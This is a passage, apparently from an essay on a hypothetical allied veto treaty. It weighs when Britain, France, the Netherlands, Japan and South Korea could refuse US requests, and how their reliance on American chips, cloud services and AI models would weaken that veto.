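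The group has two Asian members because a veto takes two refusals. If Russia attacked a NATO country, Britain, France and the Netherlands would be desperate for American help, and only Japan and South Korea might feel free to refuse. With one Asian member, there might be only one refusal. If China attacked Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would be desperate for American help, so a veto would require two of the three European members to refuse. In a trade war, France and the Netherlands would be in the best position to refuse, because the EU would negotiate for both. In the European war and the trade war, the veto would fail if either of the two freer members was too timid to refuse.

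Simultaneous wars in Europe and Asia could leave no member free to act. All five countries also depend on American chips, cloud services and AI models, so a captured American government could threaten to cut them all off at once. None of the five would be good at recognising a slow erosion of American democracy. Replacing one member with Germany, Canada or Australia would not fix any of these problems. The allies could reduce their technological dependence before the treaty took effect, but that would take years and a great deal of money.
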